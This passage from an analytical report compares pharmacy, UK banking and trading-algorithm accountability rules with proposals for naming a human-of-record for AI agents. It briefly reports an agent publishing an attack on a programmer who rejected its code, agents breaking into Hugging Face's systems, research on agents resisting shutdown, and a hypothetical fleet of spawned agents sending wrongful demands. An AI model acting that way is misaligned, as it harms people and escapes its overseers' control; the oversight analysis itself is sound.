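States limit how many pharmacies a pharmacist-in-charge can oversee, and some also set minimum hours on site. West Virginia allows her one pharmacy, plus a charity clinic if she volunteers there. Kentucky also allows one unless its board approves more in writing, and the Kentucky Board of Pharmacy's *Pharmacist-in-charge* says she should be there for at least ten hours a week or as long as proper supervision takes. New Hampshire allows two if one is in an institution that needs a pharmacist only part-time, and it requires 20 hours a week on site.

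California lets a pharmacist be in charge of up to two pharmacies, if they are no more than 50 miles apart by road. She can refuse the second if she believes it would stop her from doing the job properly, and her employer may not punish her for refusing.

Many states also limit how many technicians each pharmacist may supervise at one time. Until the end of 2025, a California community pharmacy with one pharmacist on duty could generally have only one technician, with exceptions for clerical work and some tasks such as vaccination. With more pharmacists on duty, it could have two technicians for each. The California Legislature's *AB 1503* records that the 2025 bill originally proposed four technicians per pharmacist, but the legislature reduced this to three. Another state's pharmacy board has adopted rules allowing up to four support staff per supervising pharmacist, according to NACDS,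 the National Association of Chain Drug Stores.

Other states have no fixed ratio. NACDS counted 24 of them, plus the District of Columbia, in a letter to California legislators, *Joint Sunset Review Oversight Hearing* (2025). The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy has recommended abolishing ratios. Abolishing a ratio does not necessarily let the owner decide how many technicians to have. Under one rule change that NACDS reported, the "responsible pharmacy manager" decides, and must make sure that the pharmacists on duty can supervise the technicians satisfactorily.

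NACDS argues that technicians can take over routine work and leave pharmacists more time to advise patients. It also says that no evidence suggests ratios make patients safer, and that states without them have not reported safety problems as a result. NACDS is not neutral, because the chains it represents save money when technicians replace pharmacists, and its letter does not cite any study that looked for such problems.

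A Californian union of nurses and other health workers opposed the change, arguing that pharmacists were already overworked and that monitoring four technicians would lead to more serious medication errors. The union called the new burden "orders of magnitude" greater, which exaggerates a rise from one or two technicians to four. Its reason for expecting more errors is plausible, but the committee's account of its objection includes no error rates. Others feared that chains would employ fewer pharmacists.

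The final figure of three looks more like a political compromise than an estimate of how many people a pharmacist can supervise, so treating it as a scientific limit on human attention would be a mistake.

### Dispensing machines, remote work and AI

West Virginia already requires something close to a human-of-record for automated pharmacy systems. Before a pharmacy installs or removes one, its pharmacist-in-charge must notify the board in writing, giving the machine's location and identifying the responsible pharmacist. An inspector can find the machine and its pharmacist years later because the machine stays where the pharmacy put it, whereas a spawned AI agent may exist for only a few minutes.

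California has been more cautious about remote pharmacy work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its pharmacy board issued a waiver that let pharmacists review and approve prescriptions remotely, and let technicians enter data remotely if a pharmacist supervised them through suitable technology. The waiver did not cover dispensing or the final check of the product. When it expired, California let pharmacists continue verifying medication orders remotely for hospitals, but not for other pharmacies. The board has since voted to begin writing broader rules on remote processing.

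The recent California changes concern the number, location and authority of human staff and do not address AI. Existing definitions would still cause difficulties for a pharmacy that used agents. California technicians may do only "nondiscretionary" tasks, under a pharmacist's direct supervision and control. An agent that copied a prescription into a computer would be doing a technician's job, but one that decided whether two drugs were safe together would be exercising a pharmacist's judgement. Because the ratio counts only technicians, and software is not a technician, a pharmacy could probably add 300 data-entry agents without exceeding a limit of three. Its pharmacist-in-charge would still be responsible for any violations of law they caused the pharmacy to commit.

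### Supervising a fleet like a pharmacy

The pharmacist-in-charge is more like the billing manager than an engineer is. The pharmacist-in-charge and the manager both answer for work that continues while they are away, and neither approves each action. But the electricity supplier had nobody on duty overnight, while a pharmacy has another licensed pharmacist on duty when the pharmacist-in-charge goes home. In California, that pharmacist is directly responsible for the technicians she supervises. In West Virginia, nobody may stay in the pharmacy area once the pharmacist has left the building.

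Random checks, which the California board expected of Sternberg, would also be less useful to the billing manager. If Sternberg had opened one delivery in every 20, chosen at random, and opening a delivery was enough to expose an illicit order, the chance of missing all 85 orders would have been 0.95 to the power of 85, or about 1 percent. Sampling would have worked well for Sternberg because the technician kept doing the same thing.

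If the billing manager had read one in 20 of her 300 agents' records, she would have had a 5 percent chance of finding the one agent that had misread the tariff. She would also have needed to read that record before the final demands went out. Sampling would be much more likely to catch a mistake that many agents shared, such as a faulty instruction copied to all of them.

Strict liability for records might transfer better. A company can have its software log every agent it starts and every letter an agent sends, and a human-of-record could reasonably answer for any gap in that log, just as a pharmacist must know what is on the shelves. This is a much lighter burden than answering for every mistake the agents make, but a complete log would not have stopped the 90 letters.

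Documented notice could help if the billing manager's employer pressed her to run more agents than she could oversee. She could put her objection in writing, and responsibility would pass to the company if it did nothing. The procedure gives the owner a reasonable time to respond at each stage, so it could deal with an ongoing lack of supervision but not with a sudden failure overnight.

At California's maximum of three technicians per pharmacist, 300 workers would need 100 pharmacists. Agents doing identical billing tasks may need less attention than technicians handling opioids, but it is hard to say how much less because the evidence behind the ratios is weak. States without a ratio still expect somebody to decide how many workers a pharmacist can supervise. The billing manager made that decision for the first ten agents, but she set no limit on how many more agents those ten could start.

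## The senior manager in UK financial law and in decided cases

UK financial law sets no limit on how many staff a bank executive can answer for, whereas a Californian pharmacist may supervise at most three technicians. The executive can be responsible for thousands of people, but she must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business within the rules, whoever does the work.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR) began with banks in March 2016 and reached most other financial firms by 2019. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the safety and soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.

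### Approval, statement and map

Suppose a bank wants to appoint a head of mortgage lending. The job is a "senior management function", so the bank has to check that its candidate is fit and proper (honest, competent and financially sound) and then ask the regulators for approval, which they can refuse. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) reports that the FCA decided 99.7 percent of applications within the three-month legal deadline in the latest quarter.

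The bank also submits a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the candidate will answer for. The regulators prescribe some of the entries, and the bank writes the rest to fit its own business. At TSB, the bank in the main case below, the chief information officer's statement covered the bank's IT, its plans for keeping IT running in an emergency, and the design and management of a large IT migration.

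Banks and other large firms must also keep a management responsibilities map. The map shows how the individual statements fit together and who reports to whom. If nobody's statement covers complaints from business customers, for example, the firm or its regulator can spot the gap before anything goes wrong.

Regulators leave the approval of staff below senior managers to the firm. Staff who could do significant harm, such as mortgage advisers, need a certificate of fitness from their employer, who must renew it every year. Conduct rules apply to both groups and to most other employees, with some extra rules for senior managers. One of these lets them delegate, provided they choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively.

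That rule assumes that the delegate is a person. Delegation to an AI agent would fit more naturally under the neighbouring rule, which requires executives to take reasonable steps to make sure that someone controls the business effectively.

### What the regulator has to prove

Now suppose the bank's software sends arrears notices to borrowers who have paid on time. The head of mortgage lending has not automatically done anything wrong. Under the statutory "duty of responsibility", a regulator must prove three things:

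- The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
- She was responsible at the time for managing the activity in which it happened.
- She did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in her position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

Her statement of responsibilities will often settle the second point, so most of the argument is likely to be about the third. A regulator can also use the conduct rules, which set nearly the same test. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 requires her to take reasonable steps to ensure that her part of the business complies with regulation.

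What counts as reasonable depends on the senior manager's job and on what she knew or should have known. The FCA considers whether she took care to inform herself, whether she delegated sensibly and supervised the work, and how she responded to warning signs. It says it judges her by the circumstances at the time, without hindsight. This standard is much closer to negligence than to strict liability, although no customer has to sue and the FCA does not have to prove that anyone lost money.

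Parliament originally meant to put the burden of proof on senior managers. The 2013 parliamentary commission wanted them to have to show that they had taken reasonable steps, and Parliament adopted the idea in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. If a bank broke a rule in a senior manager's area, the law would have presumed her guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken such steps.

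The government abandoned the presumption in October 2015, before it took effect. Ministers had decided to extend the regime from banks to tens of thousands of other firms, many of them very small, and thought reversing the burden of proof would be disproportionate for them. Lawyers had also questioned whether the presumption was compatible with the right to a fair trial. The Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 replaced the presumption with the present duty. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, argued that the change affected the process more than the substance.

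The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. If nobody can establish why the software sent the notices or what the executive did to prevent it, the reversed burden would have counted against her, whereas now the regulator has to supply the missing evidence. A manager whose agents keep poor logs could benefit from this. The regulator's best reply would be that a competent executive would have insisted on proper logs, so not having them is a failure to take reasonable steps. In practice, that would come close to the strict liability for records that the Californian court applied to Sternberg.

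A regulator that proves its case can fine the senior manager, suspend or restrict her approval, or ban her from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail also commits a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

### The April 2026 reforms

In 2026 the FCA and PRA made the regime cheaper to run but did not change the reasonable steps test. According to the FCA's policy summary, *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), most of the FCA's changes took effect on 24 April and the rest on 10 July, except for some misconduct guidance, which followed in September.

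Some of the changes concern who holds a post. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a colleague can stand in without approval. The firm used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved. It now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. The senior managers' conduct rules apply to the stand-in during that time. The FCA also issued guidance on when two people may split a prescribed responsibility.

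Other changes reduce paperwork. Criminal record checks on candidates remain valid for six months instead of three, and firms no longer need them for internal moves. The FCA removed overlapping certificates, which affected about 15 percent of certified roles. It also raised by 30 percent some of the financial thresholds above which a firm faces stricter requirements. Employers must now answer requests for references within four weeks instead of six.

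The change that matters most for the idea of a human-of-record is a small one to reporting deadlines. Firms used to notify regulators each time a statement of responsibilities changed. They now have up to six months, and if a statement has changed several times, they need to send only the latest version. Firms must still keep the full history, so an investigator can see who was responsible on a particular date, but the regulator's own copy may be out of date. Less frequent reporting is sensible when executives change jobs every few years, but a regulator would have to rely almost entirely on the firm's records for agents that start and finish overnight.

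These reforms are a first phase. The FCA planned to consult later in 2026 on broader changes to the senior management functions and the certification system, if the Treasury went ahead with changes to the law.

### TSB's failed IT migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds in 2014 but kept using Lloyds's computer systems. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build, test and operate it.

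Carlos Abarca joined TSB as chief information officer in October 2015. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, which he now had to supervise on behalf of its customer, TSB. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* against him (2023), SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, 11 of them for critical or important functions. SABIS was responsible to TSB for their work, but TSB had no contracts with them.

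TSB moved to the new platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, in a single operation that it could not realistically reverse. Customers' data transferred safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, branch systems broke down and some card payments went wrong. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it.

On 5 April, less than three weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to Abarca to give him "comfort" about the platform. It reported on its tests and said it did not expect the few that remained to reveal any cause for concern. Only the day before, it had asked its four most critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready. Three had already confirmed, and SABIS expected the fourth to do the same.

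The fourth supplier replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to commit to the move and give up the alternative, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of the assurances from SABIS and the suppliers mentioned unfinished tasks or tests.

On 17 April, the day SABIS completed the outstanding tests, Abarca signed a statement for the board. He devoted one paragraph to SABIS, repeating that it would have done what its contract required by the time of the move. He ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The memo recommending the move ran to 972 pages, but the board's papers did not include SABIS's letter. The next day, the board decided to go ahead.

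### What Abarca should have checked

The PRA's main complaint was that some of what SABIS told Abarca was prediction rather than fact. Abarca knew that some tests were incomplete when SABIS wrote to him. He had almost two weeks before the board's decision to ask for an updated letter and firmer confirmation from the suppliers, but he did neither.

He also failed to find out whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' answers or had proper control over their work. The contracts complied with the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the PRA held that TSB also had to supervise SABIS in practice. Abarca was the person responsible for that relationship.

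TSB had plenty of warning. Some services it had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, had problems. Abarca and other executives reported in October 2017 that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from failures was too slow. That same month, the board heard that TSB still did not understand the risks it faced from SABIS's suppliers. SABIS was still developing its system for managing them in February 2018. Abarca did not have TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could do the job.

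The PRA expected Abarca, or his team, to establish what SABIS and its suppliers had actually finished and how they knew that it worked. It did not fault him for failing to test the platform himself or to find the faulty settings and code. This standard is demanding, but someone answering for a system that others built can meet it.

The PRA started with 15 percent of the £777,357 that Abarca had received from TSB in the previous tax year, which came to £116,600. A 30 percent discount for settling early reduced the fine to £81,620, about a tenth of a year's pay. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, described Abarca's fine as the first it knew of for an individual's conduct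 under the regime.

Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable. The PRA found that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it did not show that a more careful exchange of letters would have exposed the technical faults. It did not need to show this, because his breach was failing to take reasonable steps to supervise SABIS, much as the Hyatt engineers' breach was approving a design they had not checked.

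Abarca had considerable power over the project, so he was not a moral crumple zone either. He had been instrumental in postponing the migration the previous autumn, and his own department could ask the questions. Outside consultants produced more than 40 reports on the programme.

TSB's chain of suppliers resembles the billing manager's fleet. If the electricity supplier were a bank, she would probably not have taken reasonable steps by only reading the ten morning reports, because an agent can report that a batch is complete without having checked what the agents below it did. She would need evidence of the finished work and some reason to trust the checking. If there had been an error on an earlier night, she would have to look again before running the fleet on anything irreversible.

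She had much less time than Abarca, who spent two years on the migration. But she chose to run all ten regions in one night and let the letters go out without review, so a regulator would probably treat the lack of time as part of what she did wrong.

### Named people for trading algorithms

Long before today's AI agents, financial firms ran software that acted without a person approving each decision. A trading algorithm may send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one. British rules make people responsible for these programs at more than one level.

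In its supervisory statement SS5/18, *Algorithmic trading* (2018), the PRA expects a bank to identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading. It also expects the bank to test and approve each algorithm before using it, keep an inventory of its algorithms, and have a way to shut them down. The bank's board is expected to approve how the bank governs its algorithms.

The FCA's certification rules cover people further down the organisation, including those who approve the deployment of a trading algorithm, a significant change to one, or a combination of several. They also cover those who monitor whether an algorithm still complies with the firm's obligations. The employer must certify every year that each of these people is fit and proper, and the FCA can take action against them personally if they break the conduct rules.

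A European technical standard that the UK kept after Brexit requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm behind each order it sends to a trading venue, along with the trader, trading desk or client responsible. After a bad trade, an investigator should therefore be able to trace the order to the algorithm, then to the certified person who approved it and the senior manager above them.

The United States also regulates the people who write the programs. Since January 2017, FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokerage firms, has required people to register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares and similar securities. People who supervise that work from day to day must register too. Both groups must pass the examination that securities traders take.

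According to its Regulatory Notice 16-21, FINRA aims for each firm to have at least one registered person who understands both the trading strategy and how the software carries it out. It does not require every programmer to register. A programmer who writes one component to someone else's specification may know nothing about the market, and a trader may be unable to read the code.

The certified person who approves an algorithm is probably the closest equivalent in existing law to a human-of-record for an AI agent. But the British trading rules treat deploying or changing an algorithm as a distinct event that somebody can approve, and they were not written with agents that start other agents in mind. When one agent starts another and writes its instructions, a firm could call the result a new algorithm, a change to an old one, or the old one at work. If each spawned agent counted as new,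 the billing manager would have had to approve 300 of them after she went home, but if they all counted as part of the original ten, her approval at seven o'clock would cover everything they did.

### The Treasury Committee and the FCA

In October 2025 the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned officials from the FCA and the Bank of England. David Geale, an executive director at the FCA, said firms were cautious about AI because "somebody is on the hook" under the senior managers regime (*Oral evidence*, 2025). That person might be the chief executive, the chief risk officer or the head of a business unit.

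One MP asked whether the FCA would create a senior management function for AI. Geale thought the existing framework covered it, and said that "'I did not understand it' is not a defence". He cited an earlier case in which the FCA had acted against a high-cost lender that did not adequately understand what its algorithm was doing, but he knew of no occasion when the FCA had intervened specifically over a firm's management of AI. In a separate policy on financial models, the PRA already expects the banks it covers to put a senior manager in charge of managing the models' risks.

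Geale's statement sounds stricter than the reasonable steps test, because nobody fully understands how a large AI model produces its answers. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the committee that in a joint survey with the FCA, only 34 percent of managers felt they fully understood the models they were using. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, offered a more workable standard, under which managers need nearly full understanding when a failure could do serious damage and can accept less otherwise. He said they can also limit what a model does, test it for unexpected results and install a kill switch.

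Geale said that the FCA's supervisors were not coders and would look instead at what a firm had designed a product to do, what controls it had and what happened to customers. He doubted that they would spot a single piece of rogue data. Mutton compared this with supervising traders, where the Bank cannot check every position but can check the framework around them. If the regulator checks only the framework, the senior manager has to make sure that someone inside the firm checks individual decisions.

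The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, concluded that the authorities were relying too much on waiting to see what happened. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on how much assurance senior managers should have about their firms' AI. The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA had replied by April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) records that the Treasury agreed with the committee about the opportunities of adopting AI safely.

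### The Mills Review

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills, a senior official who was about to leave the regulator, to consider how AI might change retail finance by 2030. His report, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), appeared in July and drew on 140 written submissions. It describes five roles that a person can have in relation to an AI system:

- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and works with it.
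- A consultant receives its recommendations and makes the decision.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer sets limits and monitors the results while the AI acts.

Mills thinks the senior managers regime works well for the first three. With an approver, the responsible person is still clear, but overseeing the AI is harder. With an observer, he expects firms to have difficulty showing that anyone had "meaningful human control". A regulator might know who was named in the statement of responsibilities and still be unable to connect that person to a particular decision. Models that change over time and models from outside suppliers add to the problem.

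In Mills's categories, the engineers who reviewed the agents' fixes to the Bun software were approvers. The billing manager would count as an observer, although she did not check on her agents until morning. Even the most autonomous category assumes more human attention than her fleet received.

None of the firms contributing to the review argued for a different model of accountability, but many wanted to know what steps would count as reasonable. Mills agreed that the FCA should explain this. He recommended that firms test AI systems before deployment, monitor them afterwards, and have controls that detect when a system goes outside its expected limits. He also wanted the FCA to match its expectations to the degree of autonomy and risk.

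Mills sees personal accountability as a defence against a race to adopt AI, in which firms might come to treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. He also suggests that the pressure on the regime could ease if future models become less opaque or the tools for checking them improve. But once better tools let a firm cheaply monitor 300 agents and stop them automatically, an executive who runs them without these safeguards will find it harder to argue that she took reasonable steps.

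### Guidance on AI

The FCA said in its response to the review that relying on the senior managers regime and its rules on treating consumers well had been critical to keeping up with AI. It was already collecting examples for the guidance through an online survey. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, predicted in June that the examples, though not binding, would shape supervisors' questions.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* on 19 October 2026. The guidance gives examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, its discussions with industry and the trials in which firms test AI with the regulator. It is meant to help firms apply the existing rules, according to a Latham & Watkins briefing in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026).

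David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Lawyers who advise financial firms naturally want more certainty, but the Treasury Committee had asked for it too. Examples from other firms can help a senior manager, though she still has to judge how far they apply to her own.

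The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy AI agents in financial services. The regulator reminded firms that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported.

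UK financial law is therefore clear about who is responsible for a fleet of agents, but much less clear about how much that person must do. Abarca's case is still the best guide to the extent of that duty, even though it involved no AI agents.

### The three regimes compared

The table compares the senior manager with the engineer of record and the pharmacist-in-charge. American rules vary by state, so the table covers the states whose law appears in the earlier cases and examples.

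| | Engineer of record (US) | Pharmacist-in-charge (US) | Senior manager (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the name attaches to** | A sealed design or other engineering document | The continuing operation of a licensed pharmacy | An area of a firm's business, as described in a statement of responsibilities |
| **Powers** | Can refuse to seal a design or approve shop drawings | Makes staffing decisions in California; can report an owner who does not fix a problem | Can direct staff, supervise suppliers and press for delay, within the authority the firm gives her |
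| **Standard of fault** | Gross negligence in the Hyatt case, plus responsibility for other people's work under the seal | Strict liability for drug records in California; failure to take sensible precautions for security | Failure to take reasonable steps, which the regulator must prove |
| **Sanction** | Restriction, suspension or loss of licence | Reprimand, probation, suspension or loss of licence | Fine, suspension, restriction or ban; prison in extreme cases of bank failure |
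| **Limit on span of supervision** | No number, but the engineer must be able to answer questions about the main decisions | One or two pharmacies in the states described; many states also limit technicians per pharmacist | No number; firms can divide responsibilities between managers |
| **Treatment of AI** | A tool; the engineer answers for any output she seals | No specific provision in California's recent changes; technician ratios do not count software | Existing duties apply; trading algorithms also need certified people to approve and monitor them |

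## Proposals to name one human for each AI agent

An engineer, a pharmacist or a senior manager may have to answer for an AI agent's work because the law already held them responsible for that work. The billing manager has no licence or regulator, so none of the three regimes covers her. Proposals written for AI agents could cover her, but most of them name a company rather than a person who works there.

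A responsible person and a responsible company are easy to confuse because the proposals use words such as "operator", "user" and "provider", which can mean either. The operator of the 300 billing agents could be the manager or the electricity supplier. A household seeking compensation would rather claim against the supplier, which has more money. But if the law names only the supplier, the manager may have nothing personal to lose.

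### Schiavi's human-of-record

In March 2026, Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor at the Johns Hopkins Hospital and a part-time bioethicist, proposed a human-of-record in the Undark article *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He opposes legal personhood for AI systems because he thinks it would let people blame their software for harm, which he calls "responsibility laundering". An agent can produce an apology, but it cannot bear a punishment or repair the damage. Doctors use the term "moral residue" for what stays with them after a justified decision when every option was bad in some way, and Schiavi wants a human to carry that residue after an agent acts.

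His scheme, "authorized agency", has four parts. The first is an authority envelope, which sets out what the agent may do, to whom, where, with what data and under what constraints. Permission to use email would be too vague. An acceptable envelope would list the kinds of message, the recipients, the purposes and the conditions under which the agent must stop or refer the matter to its owner. The billing manager's instruction to clear the backlog was much too broad by this standard. If her envelope had required her agents to refer every final demand to her, and the software had enforced it, the 90 letters would have waited until morning.

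The human-of-record is the publicly named person who authorised the envelope. Schiavi requires an individual with real authority, not "the system" or "the team". Naming that person publicly would help outsiders most. When an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code, the agent's owner contacted him only anonymously. However, a junior employee named on thousands of debt letters could expect abuse from recipients. A register that regulators and complainants could consult might be enough.

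Schiavi also gives the human-of-record interrupt authority, an absolute right to pause or disable the agent without having to justify it or being penalized by her institution. He cites research showing that an agent pursuing an objective can have an incentive to resist being shut down. In an ordinary office, the threat of a penalty is probably a bigger obstacle than the agent's resistance, because a manager who stops 300 agents at midnight leaves a backlog that her employer wanted cleared. California similarly forbids employers to punish pharmacists for refusing to take on a second pharmacy. A state board enforces that rule, but Schiavi does not say who would enforce his.

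The last part is the answerability chain, a traceable path from the agent's action to the person who authorised it. It should show who authorised the scope, who could have prevented the action and who must take responsibility afterwards. Schiavi expects these to be the same person. In a large organisation they may be three different people. The billing manager authorised the work, but the IT department might have connected the agents to the letter system without an approval step, and a director might have insisted on clearing the backlog that night. Naming one person makes it easier to complain, but could also let the others escape notice.

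### Answering for an agent outside its envelope

Under Schiavi's proposal, the human-of-record remains answerable even if the agent becomes capable of acting outside its envelope. Without this rule, nobody would answer for the most serious failures, and an owner could avoid responsibility by writing a narrow envelope and then giving the agent passwords that let it do far more.

An engineer in Missouri was likewise responsible for drawings made after he sealed the plans, but he could disclaim responsibility for particular drawings or refuse to approve them. Schiavi's proposal includes no way for an agent's owner to disclaim responsibility, and it may be too late for the owner to refuse approval if the agent has already exceeded its instructions.

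How harsh the rule is depends on what "answerable" means. It seems fair to expect the billing manager to explain what happened and help put it right, even if she could not have prevented it. Taking away her job for every act outside the envelope would be strict liability and give her less reason to take care. A regulator could instead ask whether she took reasonable steps to keep the agent within the envelope, for example by testing its limits and having the software enforce them. Schiavi's essay proposes no standard of fault, sanction or regulator, and does not deal with agents that start other agents.

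### A person for every automated action

An unsigned, undated web proposal, *API Liability Framework*, would assign a person to each action rather than to each agent. An API is an interface through which one program asks another to do something, such as send a letter or change a bill. An audit trail would have to link every such request to a "specific, liable human being", though nobody would have to approve the request in advance. The responsible person might be the system's developer, the operator who set it up or an executive who approved it.

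This approach avoids the question of whether a spawned agent counts as a new agent. Every final demand would be traceable to a person, whether one agent sent all 90 or 90 agents sent one each. But if each of the 300 billing agents made 200 requests, the manager could be liable for 60,000 actions by morning, and the proposal leaves open whether she would have to be at fault to be liable.

The person accountable for an AI agent can be its developer, its operator or an executive, depending on the context. British banks assign responsibility before anything goes wrong by giving each senior manager a statement of responsibilities. Without an equivalent for AI agents, the developer, operator and executive could each blame the other two.

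The proposal's main argument is that personal liability would give builders a reason to avoid private communication between agents, systems that nobody can interpret, and poor audit trails. This is plausible if the builders are the people named. A developer who could get customers to name their own employees would have much less reason to change the design.

The proposal also claims that tying actions to clear human accountability has been history's most reliable way of reducing collective harm. It offers no evidence for this, and the law on faulty products mostly holds manufacturers liable rather than named individuals.

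### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital development minister, Josephine Teo, launched the country's framework for AI agents at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement from her ministry (MDDI), emphasises that humans are "ultimately accountable". According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. The framework therefore adds no sanction of its own.

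In May, IMDA published a revised version after hearing from more than 60 companies. *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, a summary by the law firm CMS, had described the January version as tying each agent in certain systems to a human user or department that authorises its actions. The revised version also accepts a supervising agent. Under either description, a department is enough, so no individual has to be named.

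The advice on permissions is more demanding. People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have, and an agent's authority should by default be temporary, limited to what the task needs and non-transferable. Under a strict reading, these limits would have stopped the ten billing agents from passing their access to the other 300. But IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when agents start sub-agents.

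IMDA also recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending communications. Because people tend to approve whatever a usually reliable system proposes, IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. Response times are useful because a reviewer who approves 300 letters in two minutes, for example, has probably not read them.

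In one of the framework's company examples, PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. Other staff assess the risks, build and monitor the system, and approve the text. The owner is the closest thing in the framework to a human-of-record, but is accountable for the application as a whole, and PwC describes no penalty for an owner who does the job badly.

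Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

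One person could reasonably answer for far more password resets than final demands for payment. Sorting work this way may therefore do more to keep a human-of-record's job manageable than setting how many agents she can have.

### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner released a draft AI AGENT Act in June 2026. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that the bill would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, which sounds like a human of record. However, the draft itself, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), contains no clause in those terms.

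The draft would require a way to verify that an agent's request for access is on behalf of a user. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to identify or develop standards for checking an agent's identity and registration. In its summary of the draft, *AI AGENT Act*, the Office of Senator Mark Warner describes agents showing other websites that they have valid authorisation. A shop could therefore confirm that an agent had a customer's permission without learning who at the agent's provider would answer for a mistake.

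Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as part of a wider package, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate's official record, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), shows that the bill was referred to the Senate's commerce committee that day.

The bill is mainly about competition. It would let consumers use agents of their choice to shop, post or manage accounts on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Under the June draft, the agents' providers would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

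The draft makes the provider responsible, and defines a provider as any entity that operates or offers such an agent, including a user who runs one solely for herself. A hobbyist with a shopping agent on her own computer would therefore have to register and could personally face the FTC. If an engineer ran a million shopping agents for a company, the company would be the provider, and the draft does not make a named employee personally liable.

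An agent would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, a standard similar to that in negligence law. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure this, and could not use its terms of service to avoid these duties. The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. If the draft covered electricity bills, the 90 wrongful demands could count as 90 violations by the supplier.

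The draft also has the clearest rule on passing work to other agents. An agent may transfer its authority to another entity's agent only if the user has given express, specific and revocable permission. The recipient then takes on the same duties. A holiday-planning agent would need the user's permission to hand a booking to an airline's agent. The rule probably does not prevent it from starting 30 copies of itself to compare hotels, because the same provider would operate them all.

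The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill as introduced does not settle who bears the loss when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised. If a traveller asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that costs much more than she expected, the traveller, the hotel, the platform and the provider could each argue that someone else should pay. The bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user to a contract.

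### The Stop Rogue AI Act

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reported for Axios on 3 September that they were introducing the bill that day. The sponsor's announcement, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026), gives the date of introduction as 9 September.

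The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems and verify who built and who operates each one. They would also cover real-time monitoring, tamper-proof logs and the ability to revoke an agent's access at any moment. Most companies could choose whether to follow the standards, but federal agencies would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, and the bill would press contractors to do the same.

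With such an inventory, the electricity supplier could have seen that 310 agents had run overnight and which of them had sent letters. But the verified operator could be the supplier itself. Neither Sabin nor the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer describes a duty to name an individual or a penalty for one. The bill would not make individuals liable, though a law that did could use the records it produces.

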